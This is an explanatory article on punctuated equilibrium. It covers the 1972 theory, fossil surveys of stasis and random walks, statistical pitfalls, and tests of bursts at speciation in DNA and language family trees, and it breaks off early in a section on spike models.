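# Punctuated equilibrium as a general pattern of change in species, technologies and institutions

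## What punctuated equilibrium claims, and how it spread beyond fossils

Punctuated equilibrium is a theory about how species change over geological time, published in 1972 by the American palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould. They held that a typical species looks much the same from its first fossils to its last, and that most change in form happens in comparatively short episodes, when one species splits into two. Since the 1980s political scientists, economic historians and students of management have applied the phrase to states, firms, technologies and government policies. In this wider use it often means little more than long periods of little change broken by short periods of large change. That is better called a punctuated pattern, because it lacks the claim about cause that is part of the theory about species.

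### The 1972 theory

Charles Darwin expected the rocks to hold long series of intermediate forms and did not find them. He blamed the fossil record, which is very incomplete. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould objected that this defence made the expectation nearly impossible to refute, because every gap could be explained as missing evidence. They cited a 1970 study of a line of fossil snails that found an apparent jump. Its author thought a pause in sediment deposition was a more likely explanation than a real jump, but offered no evidence from the rock for such a pause.

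Gradualism is the view that large differences arise mainly by the steady addition of small changes. Eldredge and Gould called the version they found in paleontology "phyletic gradualism" and contrasted their theory with it point by point.

| | Phyletic gradualism | Punctuated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| How a new species arises | An ancestral population turns into it | A lineage splits |
| Pace | Even and slow | Rapid |
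| Who changes | Usually the entire population | A small sub-population |
| Where | Across all or much of the range | In an isolated area at the edge |
| What the rocks should show | A long graded series | A sharp break |
| What a break means | Missing evidence | Often a real event |

The theory consists of three claims. One concerns stasis, a long period in which a measured trait shows little net change. A species' average measurements may still fluctuate from one rock layer to the next, as long as they don't trend in one direction. In *Reflections on punctuated equilibria*, Eldredge (2024) insists that he and Stephen Jay Gould never meant that species didn't change at all. They claimed that the last individuals of a well-sampled species tend to look very much like the earliest, even when millions of years separate them.

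The theory's supporters also claim that a new species acquires most of its distinguishing features early, in a small fraction of its lifespan. They usually put this period at 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is one or two per cent of the lifespan of a species that lasts five million years.

The remaining claim ties change to branching, the splitting of one lineage into two that then change separately. The parent species does not turn into the daughter and may live on beside it. Long trends, such as the growth of the brain in the human lineage, are harder to explain if species stay the same. In their 1977 sequel, *Punctuated equilibria*, Gould and Eldredge answered that new species vary in directions that may have nothing to do with the trend, and that some do better than others. The trend comes from this sorting among species, much as adaptation within a population comes from selection among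 random mutations.

Any of the three claims can hold without the others. A species could remain unchanged for three million years and then change quickly as a whole, without splitting. A species could also split into two that diverge slowly. Evidence that species remain unchanged for long periods is therefore not evidence that they change only when they split. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2017) treats punctuated equilibrium and phyletic gradualism as two cells in a larger matrix of possible models.

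### Mayr's small populations

The reasoning behind the theory came from living animals. In 1954 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr described how a small population, cut off at the edge of its species' range, might become a new species. Dresow summarizes the argument in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* (2025). In an established species, the genes are closely adapted to one another, which prevents natural selection from changing them extensively. A small, isolated population escapes this constraint. It probably lives in unfamiliar conditions, and because it is small, more of its members carry two identical copies of a gene, which exposes variants that a different second copy would have masked. The genetic background of nearly every gene changes at about the same time. Mayr called the result a genetic revolution, in which the population moves from one well-integrated genetic state to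 another and at some point can no longer interbreed with its parent species.

Eldredge and Gould asked what a palaeontologist should find if Mayr was right. In the middle of the parent species' range, the parent would appear in layer after layer with little change. The daughter species would form elsewhere, in a small population that left few fossils or none. If it later spread into the parent's territory, it would appear in the rock there abruptly and fully formed, and the sharp break between layers would be the result of migration.

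Eldredge's own evidence came from *Phacops rana*, a trilobite (an extinct marine arthropod) that lived in North America more than 380 million years ago. The lenses of its eye are arranged in vertical rows. In the rocks of the old inland sea, the number of rows drops from 18 to 17 to 15 over six or seven million years. In New York, at the eastern margin of the range, Eldredge found a short-lived population in which some animals had 18 rows, some had one row partly reduced, and a few had lost that row altogether. All later New York animals had 17 rows, while 18-row animals survived inland. The 17-row form reached the interior only after the 18-row populations there had died out, apparently when the sea withdrew. A second mixed population, also in the east, preceded the drop to 15. Anyone who dug only inland might mistake the three counts for a slow reduction with the intermediate fossils missing.

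Two mixed samples are weak support for a general theory. Eldredge and Gould conceded that there was little hard evidence for either view, that their own was as much a preconception as its rival, and that fossils alone could not decide between them. Their case relied on biology. Most biologists by then believed that species form in isolated populations, but palaeontologists had not worked out what this implied for the fossil record.

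That makes the theory vulnerable if the biology is revised, and some of it has been. *Founder Events and Speciation* (2006), from Washington University in St. Louis, described Mayr's genetic revolution as still controversial after half a century, although the population biologist Alan Templeton defended it. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne went further in *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021), calling the theory "effectively dead" as a general proposition, so far as it depends on the mechanisms originally proposed for it. Eldredge has also abandoned the original explanation of stasis, which relied on self-regulation in genes and development. In 2005 he and nine colleagues argued instead that a widespread species consists of many local populations, which adapt in different directions, so their changes mostly cancel out. When the climate shifts, the species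 tends to follow its preferred habitat before it adapts to a new one. Stasis in the fossil record could therefore be real even if Mayr's genetic theory is wrong.

### How sudden is sudden, and who ever doubted it

Under punctuated equilibrium, a new species can form gradually over many generations and still seem to appear suddenly in the fossil record. Gould and Eldredge described speciation as "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". For an animal that breeds once a year, 50,000 years is 50,000 generations, enough for ordinary selection to work in small steps. Many readers have nevertheless taken the "punctuation" to be a leap in a single generation. Gould encouraged this mistake by writing sympathetically about Richard Goldschmidt, a geneticist who thought that new kinds of animal could begin as "hopeful monsters", the products of one large mutation.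 As Dresow points out, the theory concerns how the formation of a single species looks at geological scale. It is not about the Cambrian explosion, the radiation of many separate animal lineages more than 500 million years ago.

The word "gradual" causes some of the confusion because it can mean that change comes in small steps or that it comes at a steady rate. The online guide *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* separates the two meanings and says that Darwin did not use the word in the steady-rate sense. Eldredge and Gould were themselves gradualists in the small-steps sense.

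The zoologist Richard Dawkins based an attack on this ambiguity. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he retells the Exodus story, in which the Israelites took 40 years to cover some 200 miles, an average of about 24 yards a day. Nobody supposes that they moved camp 24 yards every day, so a historian who announced that they had really camped for years and moved in bursts would be refuting no one. Dawkins called the imaginary opposing view "constant speedism" and thought evolutionists had never held it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), adding that stretching the time axis on a diagram of evolution turns a jump into a slope.

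Eldredge and Gould could answer the charge that they had invented an opponent by pointing to their own profession's textbooks. In 1972 they had reproduced diagrams from a 1952 text in which lineages diverge slowly and evenly, and had quoted a 1960 text that treated an orderly series of changing forms as the highest achievement of work on invertebrate fossils. Belief in steady change lasted longer outside biology. A reviewer in the London Review of Books, discussing *Unweaving the Rainbow* and other books, referred without qualification to Darwin's belief in a more or less constant rate of change.

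Gould and Eldredge's more important answer was that palaeontologists should treat stasis, the absence of change in a species, as data. If rates of evolution simply vary, a species that does not change is at the slow end of the range and needs no explanation. Gould and Eldredge wanted palaeontologists to record what happened to every species in a fossil assemblage, including those that did not change. Gould later thought that stasis might prove to be the theory's main contribution. Dawkins granted that the two men really were radical in claiming that species either change fast or hardly at all.

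Dawkins has the stronger argument about Darwin's own views. Later editions of *On the Origin of Species* allow that species probably spend longer unchanged than changing. Eldredge also found a notebook entry from the late 1830s in which Darwin considered whether geographic separation might matter more than time in forming species, which would explain why fossils look so uniform within a formation. Darwin could hardly believe the idea and dropped it. But the claim about stasis doesn't depend on what Darwin thought or how gradualism is defined. Testing it requires counting how many species in the fossil record stay unchanged.

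### How the phrase travelled

Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had invited others to borrow the idea. Their 1977 paper suggested that a punctuational view "may have wide validity at all levels of evolutionary processes". Their earlier essay, from 1972, opens with philosophy of science and borrows from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described long stretches of "normal science" between revolutions.

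Stephen Krasner brought the idea into political science in 1984, arguing that state institutions take shape in crises and then outlast the conditions that produced them. A year later the management scholars Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli described firms that adjust slightly for long periods and then go through short "reorientations", in which strategy, structure and the distribution of power change together. The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied the idea to technology in 1990, describing how rare radical inventions open the way for many small improvements. In 1991 Connie Gersick, who studied work groups, combined theories from six fields into one general account. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the idea in 1993 to American public policy, where a settled circle of specialists may run an issue for years with minor changes until it attracts wider political attention.

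Most recently, in *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues, including Eldredge, propose "punctuated evolution" for the broad phenomenon and keep "punctuated equilibria" for species. Their glossary ties punctuated equilibria to rapid speciation through geographic isolation. It defines punctuated evolution without reference to isolation, as alternation between stability and bursts of change in any complex system, caused by feedback between the system's levels. This one term covers a very wide range of examples, from mass extinctions to cancers, stone tools and languages.

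### Stillness and hidden accumulation

Other fields also changed the theory's account of the periods without change when they borrowed it, though fewer people have remarked on this. In the 1972 theory, nothing has to build up while a species stays the same. Eldredge and Gould thought of a species as a system that resists change by regulating itself, and they attributed novelty to the chance isolation of a small group. On that account, a species that has been unchanged for four million years is no closer to changing than one that has been unchanged for 400,000.

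In the popular general version, which is quite different, pressure builds unseen until it causes a sudden change, as strain does along a geological fault. This hidden accumulation is change that builds up during a quiet period in something other than the quantity being measured, and that makes the later jump possible. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues put a form of it near the centre of their proposal, arguing that slow evolution among connected units, such as molecules or organisms, can trigger abrupt change in species or ecosystems. They cite the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, when the number of kinds of marine animal fell more than 60,000 years before the ecosystem lost its stability.

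Biologists do find delays of this sort, though not as part of punctuated equilibrium. Jablonski discusses "macroevolutionary lags", in which a trait such as warm-bloodedness appears long before the group that has it becomes diverse. Sometimes the group diversifies only after later traits join the first, which is hidden accumulation in the full sense. In other cases it diversifies only after an opening appears, such as the extinction of its competitors. Some lags are illusions, because when a group grows exponentially from a handful of species, the number of species looks flat for a long time and then seems to take off, although the growth rate has never changed.

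Researchers can also use evidence to distinguish stillness from hidden accumulation. If something is accumulating, a quantity other than the one that appears still should change during the quiet period, and an observer could in principle have measured it before the jump. Inferring the build-up only from the later jump explains very little.

### Four questions for every case

A punctuated pattern in fossils, factories or budgets can come about in several ways. Four questions help to sort them.

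1. What did the researchers measure, and at what time resolution? An episode of 50,000 years is a moment in a cliff face and an age to anyone breeding fruit flies. Samples taken far apart can turn a slope into a step, and averages over long intervals can turn a step into a slope. The choice of trait matters as well, since one may hold steady while another changes.

2. Is the quiet period still, or is there hidden accumulation? A flat line for one quantity cannot settle this. It takes a separate measurement of whatever might have been building up.

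3. Does change come by branching, or by transformation of the whole? The old form's survival beside the new one, as with the 18-row and 17-row trilobites, points to branching. A series of averages can mislead here. Gould's land snails from Bermuda include three successive forms whose shell openings, plotted in order of age, look like a steady trend. From where and when each form lived, Gould concluded that they had split off separately from the same parent stock.

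4. Is the trigger internal or external? The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. As Duran-Nebreda and colleagues observe of models in which one extinction sets off another, the loss of a neighbouring species is an internal event for the ecosystem and an external catastrophe for the organism that depended on it.

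## Fossil species: how often do they stay the same?

For decades the best-known example of punctuated equilibrium was *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans, small aquatic animals that live in colonies and build hard skeletons. The palaeontologist Alan Cheetham measured 46 traits in Caribbean fossils of the genus and arranged the species in a family tree, so that he could compare the change within each species with the change between an ancestor and its descendant. Stanley, in *Why the punctuational model of evolution is valid* (2025), still counts the tree as strong evidence. No lineage in it shows significant net change, so the differences between species must have arisen in brief episodes when lineages split.

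The example now looks much weaker. In *Revisiting a landmark study-system*, Voje, Di Martino and Porto (2020) objected to how the original work handled missing data and to its mixing of continuous measurements with traits recorded in discrete steps. They reanalysed a subset of the data that avoided these problems and found no difference between evolution at the splits and evolution within lineages in rate, direction or strength of selection. They could not rule out genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies, as a sufficient explanation for both. In an article from the University of Oslo, Voje concludes that species evolve continuously. A difference is harder to detect in a subset than in all 46 traits, so evolution at the splits may still have differed, but the example can no longer serve as proof that it did.

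To find out how common stasis is, palaeontologists need to apply the same test to many fossil series, because a single genus cannot show how often it occurs.

### Fitting a model to a fossil series

Reviewers who relied on published descriptions reached opposite conclusions. In slides for a Paleontological Society short course, the palaeontologist Gene Hunt placed them along a line, with Stephen Jay Gould at the end where stasis dominates and Jeffrey Levinton at the gradualist end. Statistical tests existed from the 1970s, but most took a random walk as the null hypothesis, and a typical fossil series was too short for them to reject it.

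Hunt, in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006), set out a method for comparing models of evolution on equal terms. A researcher measures one trait, such as shell width, in samples from successive layers of rock. For each model, a computer finds the settings that make the observed series most probable. The researcher then compares the models, penalizing those with more adjustable settings. Even the best of these models may describe the series badly.

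One equation ties the main patterns together, as Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues show in *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (2024):

dz = α(θ − z)dt + σdW

Here z is the average value of the trait in a population, and dz is its change over a short time dt. The optimum, θ, is the value that selection favours. The term α(θ − z)dt is the pull towards that optimum. It grows with the distance from θ, and α sets its strength. The term σdW is a random push, equally likely to go up or down, and σ sets its size.

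If the trait starts near the optimum θ and α is above zero, it fluctuates around θ, which is stasis. If α = 0, there is no pull toward the optimum and the equation becomes dz = σdW, a random walk in which each step is independent of the last. The expected change is zero, but the typical distance from the starting point after time t is σ√t. For directional change, a constant trend replaces the pull, giving dz = μdt + σdW, where μ is the average change per unit of time.

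A punctuation requires a change in the optimum. Suppose the optimum θ moves abruptly from θ₁ to θ₂ while α stays the same. The trait covers half the remaining distance in about 0.69/α. If that is 1,000 years and the fossil samples are 50,000 years apart, the trait completes almost the whole move between two samples. The series then shows stasis, a jump and stasis again, even though the population changed by ordinary selection over many generations.

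The equation doesn't include branching, so a good fit to a shift in θ supports a punctuated pattern but not the 1972 theory's further claim that change is concentrated at branching. A random walk in the data doesn't rule out selection, because a trait that closely followed a randomly moving optimum would look the same.

### What the surveys found

In 2007 Hunt published results for 251 series from 53 lineages, each series with 6 to 114 samples. They included 70 from molluscs, 60 from ostracods (tiny crustaceans with hinged shells), 60 from foraminifera (single-celled marine organisms, mostly shelled) and 40 from mammals. In *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (2015), Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard extended the work to 709 series and added models in which the pattern changes partway, for example from stasis to a trend. In 2016 Kjetil Voje, who later led the *Metrarabdotos*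 reanalysis, tested the three simple models on 450 series, some of which also appear in the 2015 survey.

| Survey | Series | Stasis throughout | Random walk or mixed pattern | Directional throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 2007 | 251 | 46% | 49% (random walk only) | 5% |
| Hunt and colleagues, 2015 | 709 | 38% | 53% | 9% |
| Voje, 2016 | 450 | 34% | 54% (random walk only) | 12% |

Steady trends are rare in all three surveys, which counts against phyletic gradualism. Their true share is probably even lower, because palaeontologists used to look for trends. Stanley gives the example of *Gryphaea*, a coiled oyster that attracted attention because it clearly became larger and broader over time. The palaeontologist Anthony Hallam later examined 329 other bivalve species from the European Jurassic and found no measurable gradual change of shape in any of them, although some got bigger.

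Stasis is common, but it accounts for a majority of series only if mixed patterns are included. In the 2015 survey, 63% of the series showed stasis over at least part of their length. Counting directional change the same way raised its share to only 13%.

*Evolutionary mode routinely varies among morphological traits within fossil species lineages* (Hopkins and Lidgard, 2012) tested 635 traits in 153 lineages. About 6% of the traits showed directional change, but within most lineages different traits followed different patterns. A snail's shell, for example, might keep the same width for two million years while its height changed in no consistent direction. The share of species that stay the same in every measured trait must therefore be lower than the share that stay the same in a typical trait.

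Random walks make up about half the series in two of the surveys, and they fit neither side of the 1972 debate. They lack both the consistent direction that gradualism requires and the pull that keeps a trait near one value in stasis. Over a series four times as long, a steady trend carries a trait four times as far, a random walk carries it only about twice as far on average, and a trait in stasis gets no farther.

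Defenders of the theory think that many of these random walks should count as stasis. Lieberman and Strotz, in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023* (2025), point out that the original definition requires only that a species' oldest and youngest members be statistically indistinguishable. A random walk with small steps can pass that test, and Voje has conceded that such series fit the original idea. He adds that a trait that moves back and forth may change more in total than one with a steady trend.

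Lieberman and Strotz are right that random walks ending close to where they began fit the original definition of stasis, but they go too far in suggesting that the random walks in these surveys fit it as a group. Some unbranched lineages change substantially, as the land snail *Mandarina* did in shell width. Comparing only the first and last samples is also unreliable when there are few specimens, because almost any two samples are then statistically indistinguishable.

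Some of the best evidence that Lieberman and Strotz cite comes from the tar pits of Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, which preserve huge numbers of birds and mammals from a time of major climate change. Donald Prothero and colleagues studied animals there from sabretoothed cats to barn owls and found mostly stasis, with an occasional random walk and no gradual trends. But the deposits cover only tens of thousands of years, and Hunt and colleagues found that stasis becomes less common as fossil series get longer.

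### Gaps, short series and noisy measurements

Darwin's worry about missing rock applies to these tests too. In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) simulated both the evolution of a trait and the growth of two tropical limestone platforms over two million years or more. They then sampled every metre of the simulated rock. On average, each platform preserved about half the elapsed time, but one had a few very long gaps and the other had many short ones.

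Long gaps in the record made directional change look like sudden jumps, because the trait kept changing while no sediment formed. A random walk showed a jump only when the trait happened to change a lot during a gap. Stasis looked the same with or without gaps, since there was no change to miss. The distortion depended on the length of the longest gaps. Total missing time predicted it poorly, and two places with nearly equal totals could preserve very different records of the same lineage.

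A sharp break in a fossil series is therefore weaker evidence than a long flat stretch. The statistical tests were robust to the gaps, but Hohmann and colleagues included only models of stasis, random walks and directional change, none of which has a jump. We can't tell from their result whether a gap would lead researchers to choose one of the punctuated models in the 2015 survey by mistake.

Short series cause a different error. The tests classified simulated stasis as a random walk when a series had only five samples, gave mixed support with 15, and identified stasis reliably only with more than 25. The median series in the 2015 survey had 14 samples, so some of its random walks are probably stasis that was sampled too sparsely. An earlier simulation by Bjarte Hannisdal found that too few specimens per sample cause the opposite error, making every pattern look like stasis. Hohmann and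 colleagues could not check this because they gave each sample 100 specimens.

Directional models also work poorly on sparse data. Between two samples T time steps apart, the standard model predicts an average change of Tμ, with a variance of Tσ² plus measurement error. If the measurement error is much larger than Tσ², σ² is hard to estimate. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) simulated 1,000 trends, each with ten irregular samples and realistic errors. In 439 of them, the best estimate of σ² was negative, which is impossible for a variance.

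The estimated slope of a trend could also be 50% above or below the slope from a properly weighted regression. Ergon found the same negative variances in all four real fossil series in the study, and for one ostracod species the estimated slope was 41% below the regression result. The slope errors roughly cancelled out over many simulations, so they are mainly a reason to distrust the speed reported for a single lineage. Every simulation contained a real trend with the same average step, and Ergon did not test how often researchers would mistake a trend for something else. This criticism adds some doubt to the surveys' low counts of directional change but does not overturn them.

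### Jumps without branching

Some lineages seem to change quickly without splitting. In the trilobite *Flexicalymene*, the number of rings in the tail section fluctuates around one value, shifts at about the ninth sample and then fluctuates around another. A model with a single punctuation fits this series better than stasis, a random walk or a steady trend. This pattern is punctuated, but it counts as punctuated equilibrium only if the lineage split at that point.

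In 1983 Björn Malmgren and two colleagues described a lineage of foraminifera in which evolution appeared to speed up for about 600,000 years without any branching. They proposed the name "punctuated gradualism" for this kind of change and suggested that it might be the usual pattern. Norman MacLeod later revised the ages of the layers. The apparent burst coincided with a stretch of rock where sediment had built up slowly, so a thin layer held a long period of change. With the corrected ages, the change looked gradual.

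In 2009 Pincelli Hull and Richard Norris re-examined the lineage and found that it had branched after all, and that the two forms had diverged quickly on a geological timescale. Depending on the dating and on how closely they looked, researchers have interpreted the same fossils as showing a burst without branching, gradual change or something close to punctuated equilibrium, so the case is poor evidence for any claim about how species usually change.

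An ancestor that survives alongside its descendant is a more direct sign of branching. Anderson and Allmon (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria remains the dominant pattern of morphospecies origin in the fossil record*, use this criterion to argue that punctuated equilibrium describes how most fossil species arise. Such survival is good evidence that lineages split, but weaker evidence that most change happens when they do. Palaeontologists recognise these species by their form, so they miss splits that leave no visible difference. Evolutionary trees that include living species can partly check for this problem.

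### Stanley's two tests

Stanley defends the theory with an argument based on the long lives of species, which doesn't depend on detailed fossil series. Nine families of mammals, including early tapirs and relatives of the rhinoceros, arose in the middle Eocene, which Stanley dates to between 41 and 38 million years ago. The 126 species in these families lasted 3.5 million years on average. Repeated branching would have been fast enough to produce the families in that time, but a lineage that changed only slowly would hardly have had time to turn from one species into the next, let alone give rise to a new family.

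Stanley applies the same reasoning to bivalves. Twelve new families appeared in the Late Cretaceous, which lasted 33.5 million years, while a typical bivalve species lasts 11 to 14 million years. Only two or three typical species could have followed one another in that time.

The mammal figures are less striking than they look, because Stanley's three million years cover only the final stage of the middle Eocene. On the standard geological timescale, the middle Eocene began about 48 million years ago and lasted about ten million years. A chain of about three species would fit into the full period, much as in the bivalve case, but that is still very little time for slow change to produce a family.

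The argument also relies on averages. It shows that a lineage changing at the typical rate for an established species could not have produced a new family. But the lineages that founded new families may have been far from typical, and one of them could have changed quickly without branching, as *Flexicalymene* seems to have done on a small scale. Stanley's test is therefore strong evidence against steady gradualism, but it can't establish that the change happened when lineages split.

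Stanley's other test uses "living fossils", animals that closely resemble very old relatives. If change occurs mainly when species split, a group that has split only a few times in its long history should have changed little. Stanley searched for such groups and required fossils from throughout their history, to avoid picking only the ones that were easy to recognise. In every case, including pangolins, the living members closely resembled their ancestors.

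The theory predicts that groups with few species will have changed little, but the two traits may not be independent. Palaeontologists tell fossil species apart by their shape, so a group that changes little will seem to contain few species, however often it has split. A stable environment might also suppress both change and branching. Stanley judged how much these groups had changed without using a common measure, and did not compare them with groups of similar age that had branched often. Without that comparison, his test is weak evidence for the theory.

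A study by Stanley and Xiangning Yang is better evidence for stasis. They made more than 43,000 measurements of bivalve shells and compared 19 species from three million years ago with their closest living relatives. For comparison, they measured how much living populations of the same species differ from place to place. With minor exceptions, the fossils differed from their living relatives no more than these populations differed from each other. This gives a standard for judging how little change counts as stasis, although the study leaves out lineages that died out before the present.

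Stanley has a weaker case when he calls the results of Hunt and of Hopkins and Lidgard overwhelming support for the theory. Trends are rare in both surveys, but that is overwhelming support only if random walks count as stasis and if traits that did not change within species changed when species split.

### Why would a species stay the same?

Living populations can evolve quickly. Jellyfish entered several saltwater lakes on the Pacific islands of Palau as the sea rose after the last ice age. Their descendants in five of the lakes now differ from the ocean species, and from each other, in colour and tentacle shape. The oldest of these lakes is about 15,000 years old. Since populations can change this fast, it is strange that a species should look the same after three million years. Biologists call this the paradox of stasis.

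The simplest explanation of stasis is stabilising selection, in which individuals far from the optimum leave fewer offspring. In the equation, the optimum θ stays fixed and α pulls the trait back towards it. This keeps a population near the optimum, but it doesn't explain why the optimum stays the same while climates, predators and competitors change. In 2018, Voje and two co-authors tested whether fossil series fluctuate as they should around a fixed optimum, and found no support for a fixed optimum as a general explanation of stasis.

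Habitat tracking may be one reason the optimum stays the same, and it is part of the account that Eldredge and nine colleagues gave in 2005. Fossil pollen shows that the trees of eastern North America followed the climate during the ice ages, with each species moving separately and forming forests unlike any that exist today. Lieberman and Strotz also cite a study of ten species of marine snails and bivalves whose environmental preferences stayed much the same for about three million years. Rancho La Brea is harder to explain this way, because its animals kept their shape at a single site while the climate changed. They may have moved away and come back, but that can't be determined from the fossils at one site.

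The same account held that changes in a species' local populations mostly cancel out. Interbreeding or local extinction could also erase them. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues argue that a random walk in each population can add up to stasis in the species. If this is right, single populations should change more than the species as a whole. Testing this requires following the same species in several regions at once, which few palaeontologists have done.

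Hunt and colleagues instead let the optimum move. They simulated traits that closely followed a long record of the Earth's temperature, then ran their usual tests on the results. The simulated traits showed stasis, random walks and trends in proportions very similar to those in the real fossils. Temperature swings back and forth, so a trait that follows it can change constantly without ending up far from where it started. The match doesn't prove that real traits followed temperature, but it shows that stasis can occur without a special mechanism to hold a species still.

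Extinction could remove much of the evidence of larger shifts. De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020), in *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, modelled populations whose optimal trait values sometimes move faster than the populations can adapt. When this happens, the population tends to die out, so the survivors are mostly those whose optimum never moved far. With extinction included, the model could produce apparent stasis under a much wider range of environmental change.

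These explanations can work together, and all of them must fit a pattern that Josef Uyeda and colleagues described in 2011 in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*. They combined more than 8,000 data points on body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes, from studies of living populations, fossils and comparisons between species. Over periods shorter than about a million years, change was often fast but did not accumulate. Over longer periods, species diverged more and more. The best-fitting model combined limited short-term fluctuation with rare, large bursts of lasting change. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts on the adaptive landscape in vertebrates* (2026) builds on this work and attributes the long-term divergence to occasional large shifts in the adaptive optimum.

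In that model, nothing has to build up before a burst. Suppose lasting shifts arrive at random, on average once every five million years. A series covering one million years then has an 82% chance of containing no shift, and one covering ten million has a 14% chance. Stasis would be rarer in longer series, as Hunt and colleagues found, even though the chance of a shift in any given year stayed the same. Palaeontologists who suspect hidden accumulation could check, for example, whether the number of isolated populations grew before each shift.

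## Family trees of proteins, cephalopods and languages

A fossil series usually follows a single lineage, so it can't show whether lineages in general change most when they split. An evolutionary tree covers many lineages at once, including living species that left no fossils. Biologists have used such trees since the 2000s to test whether change is concentrated at the splits, and the same test works for languages.

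### Counting the splits

To build a tree from DNA, researchers compare the same genes in many species and infer which species are most closely related. The length of each branch represents the amount of genetic change along it, not years. Adding up the branch lengths from the root to a living species gives the total genetic change in its ancestry, and counting the forks on that path gives the number of splits.

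Every living species in the tree has had the same time to change, because all of them descend from the ancestor at the root. If splitting makes no difference, species with many splits behind them should have changed no more than species with few. If each split adds a burst, then

total change = (burst per split × number of splits) + gradual change

Suppose gradual change alters 10% of the sites in a gene along every path, and each split alters another 1%. A species with two splits in its ancestry will have changed at 12% of sites, and a species with six at 16%. The slope of a line through many such points estimates the burst of change at each split. Close relatives share most of their ancestry, so they aren't independent evidence, and the regression has to correct for that.

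*Large punctuational contribution of speciation to evolutionary divergence at the molecular level* (Meade, Venditti and Pagel, 2006) attributed about 22% of DNA changes to bursts at speciation. Phillips reported at the time, in *Genetic evidence for punctuated equilibrium*, that only 30% to 35% of the trees showed a significant effect, and the 22% applies to those. If the other trees had no bursts, the average across all the trees would be about 7%. Plants and fungi showed the effect more than twice as often as animals. Pagel pointed out that hybridisation and changes in the number of chromosome sets, which can both create new species quickly, are much more common in plants and fungi.

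A statistical artefact can produce the same pattern. Suppose a site in a gene changes from A to G and later back to A. Comparing only the two ends of the path shows no change, but a species that branched off in between may still carry the G. Researchers can therefore detect more of the hidden changes on paths with more forks, which makes those paths look longer even if no bursts occurred. *The likelihood node density effect and consequences for evolutionary studies of molecular rates* (Hugall and Lee, 2007) found significant signs of this "node density effect" in 70 of 109 comparisons between neighbouring paths. In the paper's simulations, underestimating the length of a tree by only 10% produced the effect in at least 80% of cases.

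Researchers can screen for this artefact, known as the node density effect, because it makes the relationship between the number of splits and path length curved. In *Punctuational evolution is pervasive in distal site metastatic colonization*, a study of spreading cancers, 18 of 26 cell lineages passed the test for bursts, but 8 of those 18 also showed the node density effect.

The count of splits also left out extinct species, as the evolutionary biologist Douglas Futuyma pointed out in 2006. When a split is missing from the count, any burst of change that happened there gets counted as gradual change, so the omission probably makes bursts look smaller than they were.

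Even a real correlation doesn't show that splitting causes change. Ritchie, Hua and Bromham (2022), in *Investigating the reliability of molecular estimates of evolutionary time*, list several rival explanations. Populations whose DNA changes quickly may lose the ability to interbreed sooner, and so split more often. Faster genetic change may also protect a group from extinction by giving it more variety. A third factor, such as climate, may speed up both splitting and genetic change. Biologists still disagree about which of these explanations is right.

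### The same test on vocabulary

Languages also form family trees, in which words are replaced much as genes mutate. In *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts* (2008), Atkinson, Meade and colleagues counted splits in three families that together contain more than a third of the world's languages. They attributed 31% of the differences in basic vocabulary among Bantu languages to bursts of change when languages split, compared with 21% in Indo-European and 9.5% in Austronesian. Within Austronesian, the share was about 33% among the Polynesian languages, whose speakers settled the Pacific in a series of small founding groups.

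These percentages vary between studies. In *Evolutionary dynamics of language systems*, Greenhill, Wu and colleagues (2017) studied 81 Austronesian languages and got 29% for vocabulary, three times the earlier figure for the same family, and 15% for grammar. An earlier paper, *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies*, suggested that bursts might explain about half of all structural change, but that estimate came from a much simpler correlation, without the corrections Atkinson and colleagues had used.

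Jäger (2018), in *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources*, extended the test to far more families, using lists of 40 basic words from almost 7,000 languages and dialects. Linguists have identified by hand which words share an ancestor in only a few families, so Jäger trained a computer program to do it. Of the 66 families with at least ten languages, 43 showed no sign of the node density effect. The seven largest families, among them Indo-European, Austronesian and Sino-Tibetan, all had significantly more change along paths with more splits, and no family had significantly less. Most of the smaller families showed the same tendency, but a family of ten or twenty languages has too few paths to reveal a modest effect.

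Eric Holman and Søren Wichmann, two of the compilers of the database that Jäger used, had reached a different conclusion in *New Evidence from Linguistic Phylogenetics Identifies Limits to Punctuational Change* (2016). They reproduced the result of Atkinson and colleagues when they measured change by branch lengths. They then used an automated measure of how far languages had diverged from a language outside the group, on a much larger dataset. By this measure, parts of the tree with more splits had diverged no further than parts with fewer.

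Neither approach is clearly better. The node density effect can distort branch lengths, and screening may miss weak cases of it. Comparison with a distant language is insensitive, because two languages that already share few words can hardly become more different. The evidence for bursts of vocabulary change is fairly good, but it depends on the method.

### Adding a spike to each split

The regressions take a finished tree and look for bursts in it, though the software that built the tree usually assumed that there were none. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, instead estimated the tree, its dates and the bursts together. In their model, the amount of change along a branch is

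distance = (clock rate × time × relative rate) + spike

The clock rate is the average pace of gradual change across the whole tree. The relative rate is a multiplier for a single branch, so a value of 1.2 means gradual change was 20% faster on that branch than average. The spike is the change that comes with splitting, and it does not depend on how long the branch lasted.

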